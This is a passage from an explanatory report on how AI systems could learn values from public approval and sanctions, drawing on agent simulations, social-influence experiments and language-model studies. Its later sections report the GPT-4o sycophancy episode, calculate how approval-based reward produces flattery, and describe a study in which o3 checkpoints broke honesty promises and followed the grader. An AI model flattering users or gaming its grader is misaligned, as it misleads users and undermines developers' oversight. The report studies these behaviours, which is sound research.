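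An assistant can't always work out what to advise from separate scores. Suppose the man with the armshell owes nothing for it, and his in-laws need a shell for a funeral. If he gives it to them, people at home will honour him, but his partners overseas won't hear about it. If he sends it overseas, he will become better known there, but his in-laws will remember that he didn't give it to them. He may have no fixed way to weigh recognition at home against recognition overseas, and his village and his partners would each willingly choose one for him.

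## Learning from public approval and disapproval

If the man with the armshell lets his in-laws down, they will probably say so to him and to other people. If a learner could overhear them, it could learn from the village's reactions which choices the village accepts, rather than inferring what the man wants from what he chooses.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a simple learner of this kind. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), they put neural networks into video games where the networks could punish one another, and gave every player a record of all the punishments. The system is old by AI standards, but it is still the clearest worked-out example of a learner whose data are a group's reactions.

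### A record of who punished whom

The players, or agents, move around a grid and can "zap" others at close range. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second one soon afterwards costs the target ten points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Whenever one agent has another in range, the record gains an entry with four parts:

(i, j, c, z)

When agent i has the chance to zap agent j, the context c is what i saw just beforehand, and z is 1 if i zapped j and 0 if it didn't. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to drivers honking at one another, with a dashcam in every car that uploads to a shared database each honk and each time the driver could have honked but didn't.

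Every agent has its own classifier, a network that looks at c and estimates the probability ψ(c) that an agent in i's position would zap. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one entry is

−z · ln ψ(c) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − ψ(c))

If i zaps j, the loss is 0.11 for a classifier that gave this a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 for one that gave it 0.1. The classifier therefore does best when its predictions match what the group does. The formula does not depend on who i is, so everyone's disapproval counts the same.

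In training, Vinitsky and colleagues average the loss over zaps and over missed chances separately, so the two carry equal weight even if zaps are rare. Suppose half the agents in range are grey and half are red, and that others zap the grey ones 10% of the time and the red ones 1% of the time. With a plain average, the classifier would estimate 10% for grey and label grey agents as tolerated. With separate averages, it estimates about 66% for grey and 15% for red. It therefore learns what the group punishes more than usual, which is closer to what people mean by disapproval.

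The classifier's estimate, ψ(c), then feeds into the agent's reward. An agent gets a bonus for zapping somebody when ψ(c) is at least 0.5, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when ψ(c) is lower. An agent that doesn't zap gets neither. So the reward directly encourages agents to punish as the group does, but they learn to behave as the group approves only because they lose points when zapped. Much like the motivational reading, this treats disapproval as one more thing for an agent to avoid.

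### Two games

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat berries and can replant them as red, green or blue. A colour grows faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an even mixture. Half the agents get two points for a red berry and one for any other. The other half prefer green in the same way. No agent prefers blue. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each would rather leave it to the others.

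The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has apples and two kinds of pollution. The apples grow well only if the agents clean up much more of one kind than of the other, so they have to settle on one kind and share the work.

An agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and grey means that it has been eating instead. Because the designers made the relevant part of each agent's history visible in this way, a single picture is enough to judge its conduct. Hoarding shells, by contrast, doesn't change a kula trader's appearance.

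The paint also caused a problem in an earlier version of the berry game. Agents could turn grey just because the field was already one colour and there was nothing left to plant, so they learned to keep recolouring berries to avoid being mistaken for free-riders. They were working for the visible sign of work, like Graeber's students who work for the certificate. Vinitsky and colleagues changed the rule to stop this.

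Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the results with those of similar agents without a classifier. With the classifier, one colour took over more than half the berry field on average, and the cleaners settled on one kind of pollution. Collective return, the total points the agents earned, rose in both games. This total includes the penalties for getting zapped but not the bonuses for zapping correctly. The paper shows the gains in graphs without giving numbers, and individual runs varied a lot. The amount of zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gains must have come from whom the agents zapped, and when.

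Two further tests used the cleaning game, with ten runs each. In the first, agents learned only from sanctions they had observed directly. They did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with the public record, probably because the record gave each classifier many more examples. In the second, Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning after 50 million steps, when it normally stops as a precaution. Collective return rose sharply at first and then fell.

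### What the record leaves out

In these games, a missed chance to zap counts as approval, as if drivers approved of everyone they didn't honk at. Vinitsky and colleagues mention that one could instead record rewards as approval and their absence as disapproval, but they didn't try this because most research on norms is about punishment. Either way, silence would be recorded as approval or disapproval. A classifier trained this way could learn that the man must not hoard his armshell, but it could not distinguish a gift that people merely accept from one they talk about for years. Munn's account of fame depends on this difference.

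Silence can also mean disapproval. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that people often punish one another by going quiet, keeping their distance or leaving somebody out, and that online communities often do it by not replying. The informal rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. A classifier trained in a village where people criticize loudly would misclassify silence as approval in a village where people use it to show contempt. At a minimum, the record needs separate entries for praise, objection and silence, and the learner needs some way to find out what silence means in each place.

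Successful punishment also leaves a gap in the record, because once agents stop doing something, nobody is punished for it. A classifier that keeps training on such a record may stop predicting the group's disapproval, and the behaviour can come back. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the decline when the classifier went on learning. Another is that the agents may have given up free-riding so quickly that stray punishments of cooperative agents made up much of the remaining punishment, and the classifier learned to recommend those. They couldn't establish which explanation was right.

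Freezing the classifier avoids the decline, but a frozen classifier can't detect later changes in what the group disapproves of. A value learner may therefore have the least evidence about the norms people keep best. If nobody on an island has hoarded a shell for 20 years, there are no recent scandals about hoarding to learn from. Asking people what they would think of a hoarder, as Bicchieri does with her imaginary villages, should help, though perhaps not completely. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes people's sense of what is appropriate as largely automatic and habitual, so they may not know what they object to until somebody does it.

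Some groups in the first game ended up planting mostly blue berries, which no agent preferred, because of accidents early in the run. Once blue was established, the classifiers correctly learned that the group disapproved of anything else. If the agents eat whatever grows, an all-blue field earns them more than twice as many points as an even mixture, because it produces so many more berries, but a third fewer than an all-red or all-green field.

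A learner that measured value by approval would conclude that this group values blue. Watching what the agents eat would not correct the mistake, because there is nothing else to choose in an all-blue field. To find out what they prefer, the learner would have to offer them a red berry. On the evidential reading, the group's approval of blue is misleading. A defender of the constitutive reading could say that planting blue really is worthy in that group because it keeps everyone fed, whatever they would rather eat. The disagreement affects whether an assistant should help the group plant more blue or suggest that they all switch to red.

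### Working out the rule

The classifier never states a rule and only recognises situations that resemble earlier ones where somebody got zapped. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that learns explicit rules, such as "do not pick apples on somebody else's land" or "if you are a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted". Their experiments used no sanctions. The learner observes what others do and infers which of 68 candidate rules would explain it, assuming that everybody follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests.

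The calculation is Bayes' rule, applied to one candidate at a time:

odds after = odds before × P(action | rule) / P(action | no rule)

Suppose the learner initially assigns a 5% probability to a rule against picking other people's apples. It then sees a hungry agent walk past a ripe apple on a neighbour's land. If the agent would do this 90% of the time under the rule and 10% of the time without it, one sighting raises the probability to 32%, a second to 81% and a third to 97%.

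This method can learn from what agents avoid doing. If an agent keeps passing up ripe apples, that is evidence of a rule, even if no one alive has seen a thief punished, so suppressed behaviour is less of a problem than it was for the classifier. But the learner has to know what the agent wants in order to predict what it would do without the rule. It can reasonably assume this in a game where everyone likes apples. In the kula, a man who gives away a fine shell may be obeying a rule against his own wishes or doing exactly what he likes. The learner can't tell which without already knowing his wishes, which inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to infer.

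In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps, whereas learners that rely on trial and error can need millions. With five real rules in force, it had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the false ones followed logically from others. The learner also wrongly concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners happened never to let it get that dirty. It came to doubt the real rule that farmers must pay their cleaners, because the farmers often failed to catch the cleaners to pay them.

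A record of sanctions would help with the unpaid cleaners, whose complaints would show that the rule exists. It wouldn't help with the river, which never gets dirty enough for complaints or their absence to be evidence of a rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions in their framework could serve separately as evidence that a rule exists and as a reason to obey it. These roles correspond roughly to the evidential and motivational readings of recognition, and the framework would let researchers vary one without the other. The DeepMind agents rely on sanctions for both.

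### Rules with no obvious use

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested three learners that started without any rules. The learners converged on a shared set of rules, many of which did nothing useful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call such rules "silly rules" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*. They define a silly rule, such as a dress code, as one that brings no direct material benefit to anybody else when it is followed.

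The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, men used only nine of the 402 arrows they carried, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes his arrows much longer than everyone else's and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the village.

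Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what a machine would learn about arrow-making by watching these men. A machine that used IRL might work out which steps make an arrow fly well and drop the rest, including the smoked feathers. It would produce good arrows that no Awá man could carry without embarrassment. It would have missed the evidence that the mockery provides. The mockery concerns one man's unusual behaviour, so an average over everybody's arrows would hardly reflect it.

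They then simulated groups of 100 members to see why silly rules might survive. Some members punish rule-breakers and others don't, and belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half punish. Each encounter shows a member whether one more person is a punisher, and silly rules provide extra encounters at little risk. In the simulation, if a member with almost no experience believes that 60% punish, seeing one bystander fail to punish lowers that estimate to 40%. The same observation would lower a member with long experience from 60% to only 59%.

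Having many silly rules helped groups whose confidence had been shaken like this, provided members lost little by signalling that they were ready to punish. When nine in ten encounters concerned silly rules, about three-quarters of these groups still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. If the share of punishers really had fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was the right outcome because members no longer benefited from belonging. When members were already sure how many punishers there were, silly rules only left them worse off.

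Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a different benefit. Their agents gathered 24 kinds of berry, one of which was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to work. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid it. With a taboo on the poisonous berry, they learned first to punish anyone who ate it and then not to eat it. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, gave them more practice at punishing, and they avoided the poison better. But because punishing lost points, the second taboo raised the group's total only in the middle stages of learning. The researchers also supplied both taboos rather than letting the agents invent them.

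The poisonous berry taboo supports the evidential reading. It contained information about harm that no agent had discovered by eating, so other agents' disapproval was a better guide than their choices. But the two taboos look identical to an agent in the game, since breaking either one brings the same mark and punishment. To tell which berry makes people ill, a learner would need to see their health records as well as the sanctions.

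Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine that can't make this distinction will treat every enforced rule as equally important. That does little harm until following all the rules becomes too burdensome, at which point the machine should give up the silly ones first. This advice is sensible for the rules about berries, but less clearly so for the rules about arrows. The man with the bright feathers has lost much of his place among the Awá, and Turner considers recognised members of a community the most important thing people produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that silly rules are not silly to those who follow them. Still, a designer who sorts rules by direct material benefit has already decided not to count recognition as a benefit.

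### What language models know from text

Much of this research has since moved from zaps to words. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), whose authors include some of the DeepMind researchers who built the classifier, defines a sanction as information from other people that reverses which of two actions someone is more likely to take. A raised eyebrow is a sanction if it makes a guest who was about to light a cigarette put it away. A sanction here is a message rather than a number of points, and everyone who sees or hears about it also learns what is normal.

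If sanctions are messages, language models might already have the record that a value learner needs, because developers train them on large amounts of written praise and blame, in reviews, references, complaints and obituaries.

The best evidence for this comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They made 555 scenarios by combining 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, reading or kissing, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus or a church. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each scored 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked four language models to predict the average rating of every scenario, and checked how many participants were further from the averages than each model was.

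| Model | Average error in points | Participants it beat | The same, with predictions rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 82%. So text contains a great deal of information about what Americans approve of.

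The comparison favors the models, however, because they had an easier task. They predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. If half the participants rate something 2 and half rate it 8, a model that answers 5 makes no error, while every participant is off by 3, even if they all know that opinion is divided. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a person's estimate of a shared standard. That may be largely true, and they suggest testing it by giving people and models the same task.

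The models also made similar mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. All four overrated kissing at the cinema, perhaps because films and novels often show it but rarely describe how it affects the people sitting behind. All four underrated mumbling at the cinema, which is arguably the polite way to talk there. Three badly underrated reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models' ratings reflected reading a novel, while the participants pictured a hymn book. Taking a vote among several models would therefore remove less error than if their mistakes were independent.

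Americans have written about these familiar norms for generations. Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can learn norms they have never encountered. A small language model joined a group of models discussing exam questions. The group refused to share its reasoning unless the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. A memory of past discussions was not enough to learn the rule, even for a much stronger model. Components designed to infer the rule from the group's messages, and in one case from its refusals, helped a lot but unevenly.

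The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. If the rule required a certain symbol and one member of the group happened to overuse another, the newcomer tended to adopt both. Wynn and colleagues then set a 200-word limit and introduced habits that took up much of it, such as opening every answer with a sonnet. Experiments have found that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models, however, kept copying, ran out of room and did much worse at both the questions and the rule. A value learner on Gawa would make a similar mistake if it treated one famous trader's limp as part of the kula.

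*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar test, in which the strongest models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model spends 200 steps as a newcomer in a simulated café or shop with an arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by, and a red cross appears on anybody who breaks it. The model then has to run errands there without breaking the rule, which the best model did 55.3% of the time. The models could sometimes correct themselves after getting a cross, but they learned little from other people's crosses or from watching people behave properly. Training them on the task did little to change that. The DeepMind agents made good use of public sanctions like these, though they needed millions of steps.

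### A verdict and a history

Text is also an incomplete record of what people recognise, and it goes out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of a machine that learns norms from children's stories, some of which may reflect ideas about parenting that have gone out of fashion within ten years. By convention, an obituary seldom lists the dead person's faults, and most people's cooking never gets a review. A learner would have to correct for what people leave out and for whom they never write about.

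A more basic difficulty is that predicting a group's verdict does not show how a particular act came to be valued. Participants in the study by Strimling and colleagues judged kinds of acts in kinds of places, such as reading in a church, not acts that anyone had performed, and the models predicted their average judgement. To know what became of a particular act, a learner needs that act's relational history.

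In the case of the two men who each heard from a traveller that an overseas partner had praised them, a model could predict the odds of praise perfectly and still couldn't identify which traveller had made the story up. More writing about the kula wouldn't help unless it covered those two shells.

Text already provides a fairly good relational history of famous things. A language model trained on writing about *The Man with the Golden Helmet*, for example, could recount how the painting's reputation rose and fell. The developers' objection is therefore right for famous things, but it is much weaker for a meal, a lesson or an ordinary gift.

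How much it matters that praise is predicted rather than observed depends on the reading. On the motivational reading, a forecast is most of what an adviser needs, because the man wants advice before he gives the shell away. On the evidential reading, predicted praise adds no information about the gift, because the model worked it out from the kind of gift it was. On the constitutive reading, a forecast can't substitute for actual praise, so the learner would have to go to the partner's village and ask whether anyone had given any.

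## How recognition feeds on itself

Suppose the learner goes to the partner's village and finds everybody praising the armshell. Some villagers may admire it, but others may have joined in because their neighbours were praising it, and their praise may have drawn in still more people. So the learner would partly be measuring the effect of earlier praise. If the first few villagers had been in a bad mood that day, the whole village might have ignored the shell.

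### One population, two outcomes

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, set out what has become a standard economic model of this process. Applied to the village, each person either praises the shell, which counts as +1, or ignores it, which counts as −1. In its simplest form the model is one equation:

m = tanh(b(h + Jm))

Here m is the average choice. It runs from −1, when nobody praises the shell, to +1, when everybody does, so the share of villagers who praise it is (1 + m)/2. The private leaning, h, is how strongly people favour praising the shell when they ignore everyone else. J is the weight they give to what others do. The sharpness of choice, b, plays the same role as β in IRL, so a large b means people nearly always take the option they see as better.

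The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and +1. It comes from the exponential rule that IRL uses to model people who sometimes err. If the probability of praising (+1) is proportional to exp(b(h + Jm)) and the probability of ignoring (−1) is proportional to exp(−b(h + Jm)), the average choice is tanh(b(h + Jm)). The average choice, m, appears on both sides of the equation because people respond to it and their responses produce it, so a solution is a level of praise that sustains itself.

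In a village with no private leaning (h = 0) and bJ = 1.5, an even split (m = 0) solves the equation but is unstable. If 55% of the villagers happen to praise the shell one day, the equation gives 57% the next time, then 61%, 66%, 72% and 79%, and the share settles at about 93%. If 45% praise it on the first day, the share settles at about 7%. If bJ is below 1 instead, the even split is the only solution and the village drifts back to it.

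Private tastes limit what can happen in this model. Suppose that 60% of the villagers would praise the shell if they judged it alone. With bJ still at 1.5, the share who praise it can settle at about 96%, but it can also get stuck at about 18% if too few villagers praise the shell at first. A slightly stronger private leaning toward the shell would remove the low outcome.

A learner that visits only one village can't tell these cases apart. If it finds 93% of people praising the shell, the villagers may have no private leaning and copy one another (h = 0, bJ = 1.5), or they may judge independently and mostly like the shell (J = 0, bh = 1.29). The size of J also doesn't show why people follow one another. They may take their neighbours' praise as evidence that the shell is good, they may want to fit in, or the shell may really be worth more to them once others honour it. These correspond roughly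 to the evidential, motivational and constitutive readings, and the equation is the same for all three.

There is some evidence of such effects outside economists' examples. In *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, Bisin, Moro and Topa fitted a model of this kind to data on teenage smoking. They found strong influence within whole schools and within smaller groups of friends, and that it was very common for more than one level of smoking to be self-sustaining. But the levels that didn't occur could not be observed, only inferred from the fitted model.

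### The same songs in eight worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same market several times from the same starting point. Their website, Music Lab, let visitors listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part in two experiments, most of them Americans in their teens or early twenties.

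The researchers randomly sent a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the band and song names. They sent a tenth to each of eight "worlds", who also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 people and started with no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random order. In the second, the worlds listed them by popularity, which made the download counts much harder to ignore.

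In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the site ranked the songs.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. One song was the most popular in seven of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but in the other world it lost to a song that was not especially popular elsewhere. A learner that observed only that world would have had about 700 people's choices as evidence for the wrong favourite.

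A download is a very weak form of recognition. The visitors were strangers to one another, nobody saw who had downloaded what, and half of the visitors listened to no more than one song. Surprisingly, the download counts still had an effect. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where critics, advertising and friends also play a part. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much stronger it would be, or what happens when people care who the recognition comes from.

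### False popularity

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a later experiment on the same kind of site, with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, the researchers inverted the ranking in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom with the fewest downloads and the least popular one appeared at the top with the most. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with their false ranking.

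The best song did recover, however, even from the bottom of a list that people had to scroll through. Among the second half of the visitors who came after the switch, it had 75 downloads against 74 for the worst song in one world, and 99 against 58 in the other.

The music experiments gave visitors whole rankings, whereas Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, changed a single vote. Working with a social news site where users vote comments up or down, they randomly gave some new comments a false up-vote and others a false down-vote, and left the rest alone. UPI (2013) reports that the study covered 101,281 comments over five months, with more than 10 million views and 308,515 ratings.

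A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to add a real one, and it raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. False down-votes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users added down-votes while others up-voted to correct the unfair score, and the two roughly cancelled out. The false votes attracted more voters, but there was little sign that they changed the sort of people who voted. The researchers concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

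This study is closer to recognition than the music experiments are, because an up-vote is an acknowledgement, though one that takes little effort. On the evidential reading, it is a problem for anyone who counts acknowledgements, because they may not be independent. Suppose ten people each judge a comment correctly 70% of the time, and all ten approve. If they judged independently and the odds started even, the odds are now almost 4,800 to 1 that the comment is good. If nine of them copied the first, the odds are only 7 to 3, but the learner sees the same ten up-votes.

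### When crowds correct themselves

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that popularity usually moves back toward quality, although these experiments led many people to think the two could diverge permanently. A worse option can keep its lead only if the share of new people who choose it is at least as large as the share of earlier people who did. If 95% of earlier people chose it but only 55% of the next group do, its lead shrinks. The group after that then feels less pressure to choose it, so the lead shrinks again.

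He went back to earlier experiments to see whether any of them met this condition. Some of the figures are below.

| What people judged | Earlier choices for the worse option | Share who then chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of lines, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Length of lines, with one dissenter | 87.5% | 9% |
| Which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| Which urn a ball came from | 64% | 57% |
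| Wine, one glass tainted with vinegar | 88% | 17% |

The pressure had some effect in every row, but never enough to sustain itself. The Music Lab worlds were also moving towards the independent group's ranking. In the first experiment, the rank correlation between a song's downloads in a world and its quality rose from 0.57 to 0.69 in the first half to between 0.73 and 0.81 in the second. In the second experiment, seven of the eight worlds moved the same way, all but the one where the usual favourite lost.

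van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to see the correction finish. He gave 5,068 people seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two proposals for helping the environment. A control group saw no information about earlier choices, and between 31% and 41% of it chose the less popular option in each pair. Everyone in the main group saw counts that gave this worse option a false lead of about 93% to 7%.

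The first 100 people in the main group chose the worse option about half the time on average. By the end, the better option had a majority in all seven cases. A rough fit of the Brock-Durlauf equation to these figures gives a bJ of about 0.4, far below the level at which a village could get stuck.

In a further condition, people could choose only between the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the new person had no choice. The worse option then kept its lead in two of the seven cases, the election and the environmental proposals. So whether people saw the better option mattered more than whether they knew what the crowd thought. This should worry anyone who builds recommendation systems, because they decide what people see.

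It isn't clear how far this self-correction extends to the kula. The argument for it explicitly excludes cases where a group punishes dissent or where popularity makes a thing more valuable, and anthropologists usually study cases close to these. A man can judge wallpaper for himself and lose nothing, but a trader who privately prefers an obscure armshell to a famous one still can't use it to become famous, and the next trader will know that too. Correction also takes time. A chart of 48 songs can correct itself in a few weeks, whereas a shell's reputation might not change within a trader's lifetime.

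### A learner that changes its own data

So far, this report has treated the learner as only an observer, but a deployed system usually also ranks, recommends or judges things, and so it affects what circulates. Machine learning researchers call it *performative prediction* when a prediction changes the data it is supposed to predict.

Suppose a system recommends one of two songs to each of 100 listeners. Of those who hear song A, 40% praise it, and of those who hear song B, 60% do. The system initially ranks A as the favourite, so it plays A to 80 listeners and B to 20. As a result, 32 listeners praise A and 12 praise B. After retraining on these data, the system predicts that A will get 73% of the praise, which is what happens next time. If it had initially ranked B as the favourite, it would have predicted 86% of the praise for B, and that prediction would also have come true.

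Either belief is stable because retraining confirms it, and the designer can't tell from the system's accuracy that one of them is mistaken. In this simple case, the designer can fix the problem by recording who heard what and dividing the praise by the number of hearings. This fix fails if the recommendation itself impresses people, because listeners may then praise A partly for being at the top.

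The same thing could happen in the kula. If traders start asking an assistant which shells are famous, its answers will affect which shells they chase, and those shells will become famous. On the evidential reading, the assistant has contaminated its own data. On the constitutive reading, it has helped make some shells valuable, and it would be odd to call its answers errors once everyone has acted on them.

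Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend this worry from what people praise to what they want. They review decades of research suggesting that people form many preferences while choosing, using tools and answering questions. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate rather than its death rate, even though the odds are the same. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Asking someone for a preference can therefore change it.

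They propose that designers stop treating preferences as a fixed target and instead try to govern how AI systems change them, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and nobody is manipulated. This seems to describe the problem correctly. But it gives designers much more to decide, because someone has to say which changes in people's values are acceptable, and a village arguing about which shells deserve fame may have no settled answer to consult.

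### Approval without the act

Training on approval adds a further difficulty because it rewards the system for influencing the verdict. Suppose people show a chatbot weak business plans, and give a thumbs-up to honest criticism 60% of the time and to flattery 70% of the time. Developers commonly train a model to earn more reward while penalising it for departing far from its original behaviour. The optimal model under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and a smaller τ means a weaker penalty.

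If criticism and flattery start out equally likely and τ is 0.025, the trained model flatters 98% of the time, even though users preferred flattery by only ten percentage points. The thumbs-up was meant to indicate help with the business plan, but the model now gets it more easily by flattering, much as people can come to want a diploma more than the education. The calculation does not require the model to intend this.

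Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On April 25, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

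Before release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions, and they seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

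More approval data of the same kind would not have helped here, because the users really did approve. Many people's immediate reactions disagreed with a few people's judgement, and the few turned out to be right. However, OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal alone contributed. A thumbs-up is also not much like fame, because users gave it in private, with no audience to influence them. The case does show that a system can learn to win acknowledgements easily, even from people who are not copying one another.

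### Two beliefs about one grader

A model that pursues approval and a model that does what its developers intended behave identically as long as the intended behaviour is what earns approval. The same difficulty arises with the man who might value either the giving or the praise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds of language model apart by changing what a model believes about its audience.

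The audience here is the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who want the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured

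gap = R(grader wants f, developers don't) − R(developers want f, grader doesn't)

where R is how often a copy does f. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader.

They avoided stating the grader's wishes in the instructions, because models often recognise that as a test and act accordingly. They also needed the grader's preferences to conflict with someone else's. If a model is told only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may adopt the style because it infers that users like it too. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please every time.

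Then they applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
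|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents in favour of finishing the task changed little. But it became strikingly more honest when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. Its honesty depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also followed the grader more on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, although the strength of the trend varied. When the researchers set users against developers without involving the grader, behaviour changed little over the course of training.

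Training a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. This fits the idea that rewarding a model for one kind of cheating can teach it to pursue verdicts in general.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested, mostly coding. They also don't separate a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that goes along with the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Neither motive is the same as wanting esteem, and an automated grader is a poor model of a village. But the result bears on the looser constitutive reading, because it shows that researchers can test whether an imagined audience is guiding behaviour. The equivalent test for the man with the armshell would be to convince him that his in-laws admire generosity and his partners admire thrift,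 and then convince him of the reverse, which would be difficult and rather cruel.

### Separating taste from influence

A learner has several ways to find out how much of a verdict comes from copying, and Music Lab used most of them. One is to compare groups that started alike but developed separately. In the village with no private leaning, each new shell has an even chance of ending up at 93% or 7%. If eight such villages judged the same shell without contact, the chance that all eight would agree is less than 1%. With three villages it is 25%, so a few islands are not enough to rule out agreement by chance. Real islands also differ in their tastes, and kula traders carry opinions between them along with the shells.

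A designer with a large platform can randomise exposure instead. The recommendation system could play each song to a random tenth of its listeners regardless of popularity, and hide the rankings from some of them. The designer could then measure how people respond to each song and how much the ranking adds, though some listeners would get worse recommendations. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor went further and forged votes. This is fairly harmless for a comment, but it would amount to fraud if a learner did it with a shell that somebody was about to buy. Varying the order of true reports would be more honest, but the learner would learn more slowly.

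The A/B test of GPT-4o illustrates the risk of relying on experiments alone. It could show that a new model won more approval, but not whether the model deserved it. To judge that, the learner needs an outcome that the system can't improve by pleasing people, such as whether the business survived.

The easiest precaution is to record people's judgements before they see anyone else's. A learner can ask each person for a private judgement, then show the totals and ask again. The difference between the two answers estimates the influence of the totals, and the first answers come much closer to the ten independent judgements in the earlier calculation. But if Kanwal and Tran are right that asking changes preferences, someone who has just written down a private judgement may defend it more stubbornly than someone who has only half formed one.

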